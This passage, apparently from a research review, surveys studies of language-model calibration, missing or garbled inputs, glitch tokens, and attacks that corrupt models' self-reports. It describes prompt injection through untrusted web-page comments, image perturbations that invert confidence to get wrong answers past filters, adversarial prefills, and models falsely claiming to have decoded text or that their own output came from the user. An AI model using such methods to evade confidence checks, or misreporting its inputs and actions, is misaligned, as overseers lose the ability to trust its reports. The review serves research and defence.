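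On US medical licensing questions, the model got 72.2% right without searching, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.781. On a broader set of health and biology questions, it got 80.8% right, with an AUROC of 0.891. On specialist questions with ten options, accuracy fell to 14.8% and the AUROC to 0.506, which is practically chance. Searching for every question made little difference on the easier sets but raised accuracy by 11.2 points on the specialist set, where the model's confidence was almost useless for telling which answers were wrong.

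Guessing accounts for part of this drop. With ten options, a model that can answer 5.3% of the questions and guesses the rest will get 14.8% right, and nearly two thirds of its right answers will be lucky guesses. Even if its confidence perfectly separated guesses from other answers, its AUROC would be only about 0.68, because it couldn't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The model did better than the 10% expected from guessing, as She and colleagues point out, but the margin is too small to leave much self-knowledge to measure.

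Their results for newer models are more informative, because those models got between 30.5% and 57.5% of the specialist questions right. These models stated their confidence in words or numbers. Three of them, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87 on the licensing questions but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the specialist ones. Guessing cannot explain a fall that large at those accuracies. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were already close to chance on the licensing questions, so the change in difficulty can't have caused their failure. But the licensing figures are rough, because each model answered 200 questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight wrong.

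She and colleagues also report that high confidence on specialist questions sometimes accompanied wrong answers. On a sample of 200, most measures had AUROCs near 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. But that sample contained only about 30 right answers, which gives a standard error of nearly 0.06, and the AUROC in their main results was 0.506. The evidence that confidence was unrelated to correctness on these questions is much stronger than the evidence that it was higher for wrong answers.

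Rescaling cannot restore a lost ranking, and none of their more elaborate corrections did either. The best raised the AUROC only to 0.507. They also trained a classifier to recognise specialist questions. It could distinguish these from licensing questions but could not predict which ones the model would get right. Its output could still support a cruder policy of searching the literature for every question in an unfamiliar batch.

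Stated confidence can also be inaccurate on an unfamiliar kind of task, even when the inputs stay the same. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B tables of data about 300 hospital patients and asked it to predict who would develop acute kidney injury. Across four versions of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 49% to 75.3%, but average stated confidence stayed between 85.6% and 93.7%.

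The model's confidence changed with the form of the prompt. It was 0.856 for both versions without worked examples, including the one on which the model failed to identify any of the patients with kidney injury. It rose to about 0.94 when the prompt contained four worked examples. Adding a list of the patient's most important risk factors to those examples raised accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3% but hardly affected confidence.

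The language model's confidence also didn't reflect which patients were difficult. When Dasula and colleagues divided the patients into three groups by how sure a conventional statistical model was about them, the language model's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 73.8%, but its average confidence ranged only from 0.934 to 0.943. With worked examples in the prompt, its AUROC was 0.533, where 0.5 is chance level.

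Dasula and colleagues got a useful estimate only by training a second predictor, outside the language model, on several signals, including how far the language model and the statistical model disagreed about which risk factors mattered. This predictor cut the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080 and raised the AUROC to 0.710. A simpler predictor cut the error further, to 0.043, but its AUROC was only 0.551, so it ranked cases little better than chance. The researchers trained and tested both predictors on different splits of the same 300 patients, so the results do not show whether either would work at another hospital or on another disease.

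### Confidence that tracks agreement instead of accuracy

*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers an explanation for why confidence can rank trivia answers well after training on maths, yet fail on specialist medicine. The researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects it tracked their consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one answer over the others.

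Models learned to report consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new datasets. They learned to report accuracy later, and only on data similar to the training data. The training did not seem to give them a general ability to recognise errors they make with confidence.

Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy. A model that knows who won a minor tennis final in 1987 will name the same player each time, while one that doesn't may name different players. Confidence based on consistency will then rank answers well even on an unfamiliar subject, although it may be too high or too low overall. The ranking becomes unreliable when the model makes the same mistake every time. She and colleagues found this on specialist questions, where agreement among five repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.522. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which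 learns directly from agreement.

This account fits the studies, but they do not prove that consistency caused their results. It suggests testing a new deployment by collecting questions that the model repeatedly answers the same way and measuring how many of those answers are right. If many are wrong, neither agreement between answers nor confidence trained elsewhere is likely to reveal the errors.

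### Adapting the model when the inputs change

The remedies discussed so far finish their training before deployment. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) introduces SECL, a method that adjusts a model while it is in use, without labelled answers. SECL relies on the fact that models tend to judge answers better than they produce them.

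SECL monitors how uncertain the model is about its next words. If that uncertainty rises enough above its recent average, SECL treats this as a change of subject and recalibrates the model over the next 50 questions. For each question, an unmodified copy of the model estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The copy also evaluates several alternative answers for comparison, because models tend to approve any answer they are shown. If the resulting estimate differs enough from the model's stated confidence, SECL slightly adjusts the model's weights to move its confidence towards the estimate, aiming for a step of at most 7.5 percentage points.

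Hedna and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on a stream of 2,000 questions. The subject changed every 500 questions, from school maths to general knowledge, then science, then common misconceptions. Over the whole stream, calibration errors fell from between 0.170 and 0.256 to between 0.050 and 0.110, a reduction of 56% to 78%. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its original value.

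The ranking remained weak. It improved in one model, from an AUROC of 0.510 to 0.587, and got worse in the other three, which ended between 0.521 and 0.643. The judgements SECL learned from had AUROCs of 0.650 to 0.718, so an overseer who wants to find individual errors would do better to use those judgements directly, although this takes more computation.

The order of subjects also affected the result. When Hedna and colleagues reversed it, the calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 0.225 to 0.189, compared with 0.083 in the original order. Another model, Qwen 2.5-3B, did not benefit, because its judgements were no better calibrated than its stated confidence. When the researchers replaced the judgements with agreement among ten repeated answers, one model's error rose from 0.170 to 0.432, because SECL had trained it to be confident in answers that were consistently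 wrong.

The detector responds to rising uncertainty, so it would also miss a new kind of input that the model misreads with complete confidence. A short burst of unusual inputs could end before the model has adapted. In one test, the remaining error more than doubled when the recalibration period was cut from 50 questions to 20.

### Results on frontier models

Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading laboratories on questions whose supporting evidence was either easy to find or buried among other material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and were right 82.9% of the time when the evidence was easy to find, compared with 98.4% and 81.4% when it was buried.

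GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence below 90 for only five of its answers to the buried-evidence questions. Four of those were wrong, so low confidence was a useful sign of error, but a reviewer who checked only these five answers would have caught just 4 of the model's 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clear and mildly overconfident when it was buried, and its confidence varied more from one answer to the next. Frontier models are therefore not inevitably as overconfident as GPT-5.6-sol.

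Confidence was less accurate on a less familiar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge the age of an answer's author. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The differences in average confidence between models were large and stable, so a user could have learned more from a confidence figure about which model had produced it than about whether the judgement was right.

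Research mathematics is a more extreme change in difficulty. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the conjectures.

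## Do models notice when an input is missing, garbled or unanswerable?

An open conjecture is hard, but the prompt contains everything needed to understand it. Many everyday requests are incomplete because a user forgets to attach a scan, a file arrives as gibberish, or a maths problem leaves out a number. Reporting lower confidence would not help much in these cases. It is more useful for the model to say what is wrong with the input, which it can do only if it notices the problem.

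### Questions about images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without the images. The questions covered 20 categories, with ten in each, from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Most prompts contained only the question, but a few ambiguous ones, such as one about the phase of the moon, also included an instruction to answer from the image.

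The researchers counted an answer as a failure, which they call a mirage, if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. GPT-5 judged the answers. The models tested, including GPT-5 itself, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed more than 60% of the time on average.

The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, and each cited the features a textbook would list.

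When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models failed 90% to 100% of the time. Models failed less often in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. But they did about as badly in the apps once the prompt included the false line "Number of attachments: 1". The false line partly explains those failures, but software that passes files to a model could easily produce such a line when an upload fails.

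The researchers used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore cause a false alarm as well as false reassurance.

Four models also kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six standard image benchmarks without the images. On one set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, a ratio of 71%. Guessing accounts for part of this, since a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. The prompts also required models to choose exactly one option, which left them no proper way to decline. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether models notice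 a missing image, but they do show that a right answer doesn't prove the model used the image.

In a further test, GPT-5.1 answered the same questions after being told that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On the broadest, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The model had lost no information, so Asadi and colleagues suggest that it reasons cautiously from the text when it is told the image is missing, but otherwise behaves as if it had an image and exploits hidden patterns in the questions.

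This is a hypothesis, because the comparison covered only one model, the extra instruction also asked for reasons, and the researchers did not examine the model's internal activations. If it is right, the model's caution depends on someone else telling it what it should report itself.

### Why ignoring an image costs so little

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model learns by assigning a high probability to the correct answer A, given a question Q and an image V. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference between their average losses is

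L(ignores images) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to one kind of yes/no question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then adds 0.47 bits to the average loss per question, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. If the answer is "yes" 99% of the time, ignoring the image adds only 0.08 bits. So the more predictable the answer is from the text, the less training pushes the model to use the image.

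Ordinary training data also pair every question with a relevant image, so the loss does not depend on what the model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

The symbol ∅ stands for the missing image, and p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image v given question q. People tend to collect images because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the excess of disease in the invented scans. The formula for the loss is a theorem about ideal models, while the averaging is an assumption that fits the observed behaviour. If that assumption is correct, the missing image is another case in which the same gap in training spoils both the answer and the report.

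The researchers also gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 4,750 benchmark questions with the images removed. On average, the models answered 86% of the microscopy questions and declined almost none. On questions about writing in photographs, they answered 33% and declined 49%. Having the image raised accuracy by three percentage points on the microscopy questions and by 75 points on the photograph questions, so the models declined more often where the image mattered more.

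However, the format of the questions may be the real reason. The microscopy questions were multiple choice and nearly all of the others were open-ended, and the pattern largely vanished when the researchers compared questions of the same format. A list of options may be enough to prompt an answer. The results for GPT-5.5 are also hard to interpret because 79% of its responses were empty when no image was provided.

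### Training a model to report a bad image

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called TIDE. The first stage trains the component that passes image information to the language model, so that it matches questions with the right images. The second shows the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and otherwise to decline, stating that the image is blank or does not show what the question asks about.

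The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models, some of them more than once with different random seeds. The models treated a black or wrong image as valid evidence in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases before training and in 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The table gives the average of four training runs for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Answers as if it were valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
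| Unrelated image | Answers as if it were valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answers as if it were valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to report images that were obviously wrong, but it still accepted about a quarter of those that merely came from the wrong patient or document. It also declined to answer too many questions that came with the correct image, though this varied a great deal between runs. In the worst case, a version of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of these questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

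Training a model to report one kind of fault also did not make it check its input in general. Training Qwen only on correct images raised its failure rate on bad images from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images to the training eliminated failures on black images, but the model still accepted 91.6% of the wrong images. Teaching it to decline unanswerable questions about correct images left a failure rate of 77.3%. The full training reduced failures on another benchmark from 38.0% to 5.2%, but that benchmark had the same kinds of faults.

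Prompts alone could push the untrained Qwen to either extreme. An instruction to answer directly doubled its failure rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%. Asking it to judge first whether the image supported the question cut the rate to 0.8%, but it then also declined 71.4% of the questions that had the correct image. An overseer could therefore learn very little from its refusals about whether an input was bad. After TIDE training, the instruction to answer directly raised the failure rate by less than two points.

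Larger models may need less help. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the failure rate before this training was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion. Training lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate to 10.1%. Outsiders cannot run this training on commercial models such as GPT-5.5. A separate detector could catch about as many bad images for Qwen as the training does, but Qwen would then answer fewer valid questions correctly.

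### Questions with no answer

A text prompt can be incomplete in the same way. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. The researchers made others by deleting the background information from maths and science problems.

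One study measured how often models abstained when they should have, whether by declining to answer, expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem with the question. The results ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with famously unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset. Model size made little difference, with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstaining about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

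Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, or declining to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one maths dataset.

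A likely reason is that this training rewards definite answers that a program can check. The Tülu 3 models, which their developers released at each stage of training, support this explanation because abstention dropped during the stage that rewarded such answers.

The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, so a user who reads only the answer misses the warning. Reading the reasoning only partly solves this, because models also express doubts about questions they can answer. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were mistaken, especially for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to stop and criticise its own work.

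In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, partly on school maths problems with one necessary fact removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop as soon as it noticed. Even so, every model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while their non-reasoning counterparts were on average better at abstaining.

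Another model then labelled each sentence of the reasoning, and the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter. The models often carried on anyway, for example by assuming a typical number of students for a campus and calculating with that. By contrast, the 83 people in a comparison study spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones more often than chance.

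The proposed remedy is a reward that penalises reasoning after the gap has come up:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. If it continues to sentence 40, it earns 0.125 for guessing or 0.625 for abstaining. If it abstains after sentence 12, it earns 0.917. A model could also raise its score by delaying the first mention, but the researchers found that the first mention stayed in roughly the same place or moved earlier as the reasoning got shorter.

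Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). The models' reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from efficiency. A simpler reward for right answers and justified abstentions also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only two points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so practice with such questions probably accounts for much of the improvement. The new reward's clearest advantage over the simpler one is that the models stop reasoning sooner. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning even more, but it lowered accuracy by nine points.

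### Messages that are unfinished or garbled

Some models misreport what the user sent. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes sending Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below" and a dash. The model wrote a passage of its own and, when asked why, consistently claimed that the passage had come from the user's message.

The post suggests that the model treats the message as incomplete and continues it, as a model without chat training would. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, Austin's Nerdy Things cites a similar explanation for odd replies to messages made up of punctuation. The failure is not consistent. *What Claude saw below* reports that, on the first attempt at the same trick, Claude replied that nothing had arrived.

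Garbled text can lead to an equally false report. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) rewrote each of 300 harmful requests in six ways, such as adding emojis, swapping characters or encoding the whole text and asking the model to decode it. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters responded to every version.

The models misunderstood 0.3% of the plain requests, 36.5% of those with swapped characters and 65.6% of the encoded ones. They often claimed to have decoded the message and then answered a different, harmless request. When asked for ransomware, Mistral 7B gave the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and when asked about breaking into a wireless network, it gave instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. Someone who cannot read the encoding cannot easily tell that the claim is false.

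Maddula did not count these false announcements separately. The 65.6% also includes other errors, such as calling readable text illegible. It may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge reported misunderstandings more often than a human annotator did. The study had no harmless requests for comparison. Larger models may decode such text without difficulty.

The same failures can make a model look safer than it is. Together, the five models gave 1,500 responses to the plain requests, and 343 contained harmful help. When the models received encoded versions of the requests behind those harmful responses, they gave no harmful help, but 299 of the new responses were misunderstandings and only 34 were clearly safe. A test that counted only harmful answers would have shown a large improvement in safety, which might disappear in a model that could read the encoding.

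### Words that a model barely saw in training

An input can look normal to a person but reach the model garbled. A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these tokens instead of the letters. The usual way to build the vocabulary is to start with the smallest units, merge the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text into a new entry, and repeat until there are tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

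The model represents each vocabulary entry, or token, as a list of numbers called a vector. It learns a useful vector when the token appears many times in training. If a string is common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model, its vector remains poorly trained.

Some vocabulary entries are rare because the tokenizer uses them only to build longer ones. For example, the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B contains "rastructure", a step towards "Infrastructure". In ordinary text the tokenizer almost always completes the longer word, so the model hardly ever receives the fragment alone.

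Researchers call vocabulary entries that cause strange behaviour glitch tokens, a famous early example being "SolidGoldMagikarp". The basic test is to ask a model to repeat the string, which should be trivial. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for the tokens that left a model most uncertain about what to write next. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 candidates were glitch tokens. High uncertainty in the model's probabilities is therefore often a sign of a glitch token, but a user who sees only the finished text would miss it.

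Current open models still have these tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry in ten models, including several from 2026, by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries failed at least one test. Counting any single failure is a very broad definition, since a model that reads whole tokens may miscount the letters of a word it understands. Of the entries that failed, 15% to 29% failed only the counting test.

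The consequences can go beyond spelling. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but without the space, it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and tested them in three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing a name in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

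Splitting such a token into better-known pieces that spell the same text fixed 85.1% of the entries that had failed the original tests, so most of the failures came from the tokens rather than the tasks. The study did not include questions about how confident the models were, so it cannot show whether they had any sense that something was wrong.

The evidence for commercial models is much thinner. Tang and colleagues cite user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the Opus 5 report is about the unfinished message, which contains only common words.

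### The emoji that does not exist

Models can also be wrong about what they can write. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Theia Vogel investigated why models insist that there is a seahorse emoji. There has never been one, and the emoji standards body rejected a proposal for it in 2018. According to duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 and Claude said that it existed, and many people believe the same. Vogel suggests that models may have learned this from such people, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that have emojis.

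That explains the false belief, but not what happens when a model tries to write the emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. To write a word, a model builds an internal vector h that resembles the stored vector of the token it wants. The last layer then compares h with the stored vector uₜ of every entry t in the vocabulary:

scoreₜ = h · uₜ

For an existing emoji, the matching entry gets the highest score. For the seahorse, the model builds a vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", but no entry matches it. Some entry must still score highest, so the model writes a different emoji. This calculation cannot signal that the seahorse emoji is missing.

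*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) calls this a vocabulary gap. The model can represent a seahorse emoji without detecting that it can't write one. It can compare the wrong emoji with the intended one only after writing it. It may then correct itself and try again, but the next attempt goes through the same last layer and hits the same gap. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 struggled to reach an answer instead of saying it didn't know, and that Claude did little better.

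## Can an attacker corrupt what a model says about itself?

An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that mislead a model, as unfinished messages and badly learned tokens do by accident. Making the model report too much confidence gets a wrong answer past a system that checks only doubtful ones, while making it report too little causes the system to discard good answers or give its reviewers needless work. An attacker who can write text into the model's own turn may also get the model to accept that text as its own and give a false account to anyone who later asks what happened.

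### Rewording a question to lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the stated confidence of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They searched for small changes to a question, such as typos, synonyms and missing words, that would do this without changing the question's meaning much.

The paper's main result is that attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, but most of them lowered it far less. Two attacks that changed words in the question lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 percentage points. They had no effect on most questions and lowered confidence by about 18 points on the rest. The researchers got one drop of 29.5 points by adding an optimised string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. This was with Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, using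 one way of asking for confidence. Across all settings, such strings lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points in Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points in GPT-3.5. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, changes to the question lowered confidence by 4 to 7 points.

Answers were less stable than confidence. The stronger of the two word-level attacks changed 42% of the correct answers and 74% of the incorrect ones. This makes the drop in confidence harder to interpret, because a model that has switched to a wrong answer should be less confident in it. Confidence changed most on questions where the answer changed, but Obadinma and Zhu also found that the attacks left the models noticeably underconfident.

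Two common defences, paraphrasing the prompt and combining the results from several slightly scrambled copies of it, removed little of the attack's effect and often changed the model's confidence even when there was no attack. Filters that look for suspicious text, another common defence, usually let most of the altered prompts through.

### Wrong answers that keep their confidence

Overseers usually worry more about false confidence than about false doubt. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise models' confidence, and expected such attacks to have less effect because confidence was already high. But an attacker may only need to make the answer wrong while leaving the confidence unchanged.

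Ordinary attacks already make models' stated confidence less reliable. When Obadinma and Zhu used existing attacks designed only to cause errors, the models' accuracy fell but their stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. They also deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The models' answers changed more and more often, but their average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone.

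Newer models can be just as insensitive. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the confidence scores of reasoning models clustered around 93% to 95% whether their answers were right or wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

The most recent test used decision models, which choose from a short list of actions and return a probability for each instead of writing text. They are fast enough to operate a web browser. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models, including OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1, 1,440 calculation tasks on made-up web pages. The researchers then added an untrusted comment to each page. Some comments stated a wrong result, while others implied one by misstating what the numbers meant. The correct figures stayed on the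 page.

On clean pages the models chose correctly 91.0% of the time, with an average calibration error of 0.026. Either kind of comment raised that error to about 0.36. On 81.2% of the tasks, at least one of the two comments led the model to take the wrong action the attacker wanted. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of the decisions that went wrong had a confidence of at least 0.8. Raising the confidence threshold therefore failed to screen out the attacks, and sometimes increased the error rate among the decisions that passed.

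False results worked best on hard calculations, which the models could not reliably do themselves. False meanings let the attacker cause the wrong-Paris mistake on purpose. They worked best on easy calculations, because the models then calculated correctly from the wrong numbers. One model, Jev 1.14, got every addition task right on clean pages but chose the attacker's answer in 88.8% of them when the comment redefined the numbers.

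A short reasoning step prevented most of these errors. GPT-6 Luna has the same base model as Luna Decisions but can reason before it answers. On 48 of the tasks with false comments added, it was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 38.5% for Luna Decisions. It averaged fewer than 30 reasoning tokens, though its response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Telling decision models to treat outside information cautiously was less dependable. This instruction made false results less effective, but it made false meanings more effective in three of the four models.

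Li and colleagues measured probabilities that the system returned, which may behave differently from confidence that a chatbot writes out. There is still little evidence on how well the stated confidence of current frontier chatbots withstands an attacker who targets it.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

When an attack changes both a model's answer and its confidence, it is hard to tell whether self-knowledge has failed separately. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tried to lower a model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones without changing the answers themselves. They altered images slightly, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255, and rejected any alteration that changed even one character of the model's answer.

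They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about images. The main results cover seven measures of confidence taken from inside the model, such as the probability of the answer's words or the output of a probe. The median AUROC of these measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack, depending on the model and question set, and 0.09 or lower after it. This means that after the attack, wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones.

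That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge could still push the AUROC below chance, to between 0.26 and 0.46, on the two measures tested this way. The researchers also set a filter to accept 10% of wrong answers on ordinary images. In the worst case, the attack got the filter to accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

The task had not become harder for the model, and its answers were identical. An unchanged answer is therefore no evidence that the model's confidence in it is still sound. A single misreading that spoils both the answer and the confidence cannot explain this result.

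This attack needs full access to the model's weights and a separate calculation for each image, so it mainly threatens openly released models. Ordinary image compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the model's confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

Training the probes to resist the attack made them less informative. In one case, stronger training raised a probe's AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered it on ordinary images from 0.865 to 0.629. A separate model that checked the answers had an average AUROC of 0.66 without an attack, 0.57 when the attacker had no access to the checker, and 0.29 when the attacker had full access.

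### When someone else writes the model's words

Many systems let the user or developer write part of the model's turn, which is called prefilling. This has legitimate uses, such as setting the format of a reply. But an attacker can also use it to make the reply begin by agreeing to a harmful request, and the model may then go on to comply.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models object when someone changes their words as they write. In answers by 19 open models, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word or phrase before the model continued. The swaps affected the models' predictions. After a swap, the average surprisal of the next few words (−ln p for a word with probability p) was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an undisturbed answer, so a typical word was 6% to 42% less probable.

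The models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted. Some replies gave an invented explanation instead. For example, when "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!".

The program also replaced "the" in any comment the model made about the odd word, which made a clear report difficult. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the word. Cetoli never asked the models whether anyone had interfered, so these results show what models volunteer, not what they could report if asked.

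### Do models disown harmful replies that an attacker started?

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks. For each request, the researchers collected the model's normal reply and another that began with an adversarial prefill. They then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

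On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. That figure alone does not measure recognition, because a model could get a low score by disowning everything. The researchers therefore define a recognition gap:

recognition gap = P(claims reply | normal reply) − P(claims reply | prefilled reply)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points, claiming 86.8% of its normal replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps. The comparison with normal replies matters because Qwen3-4B claimed only 5.5% of the harmful replies that the attack produced, the lowest rate of any model, yet showed little ability to tell them from its normal replies. Gemma-3-4B claimed 75.2% of the harmful replies.

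The main results cover only requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused. In most of these cases, the comparison must have been between a refusal and a harmful answer. A model could therefore get a large gap by saying it meant refusals and didn't mean harmful answers, without detecting the prefill. The question of whether the model meant the reply is also ambiguous. The attacker wrote only the opening and the model wrote the rest, so a model that says it meant the reply is not entirely wrong.

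The answers depended heavily on the question. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters nearly always said no, whether or not there had been a prefill, so Qwen3-14B's gap fell from 74.1 points to zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B still had gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points on this question.

Two further experiments suggest that much of the apparent recognition comes from the mechanism that makes models refuse harmful requests. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues edited six models to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusal. The recognition gap shrank to within six points of zero in every model. Suppressing random patterns also reduced the gap in some models, and in Qwen3-14B by about as much, so refusal may not be the only mechanism involved. The evidence is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, whose gap averaged 17.6 points with a random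 pattern suppressed and was 2.4 with the refusal pattern suppressed.

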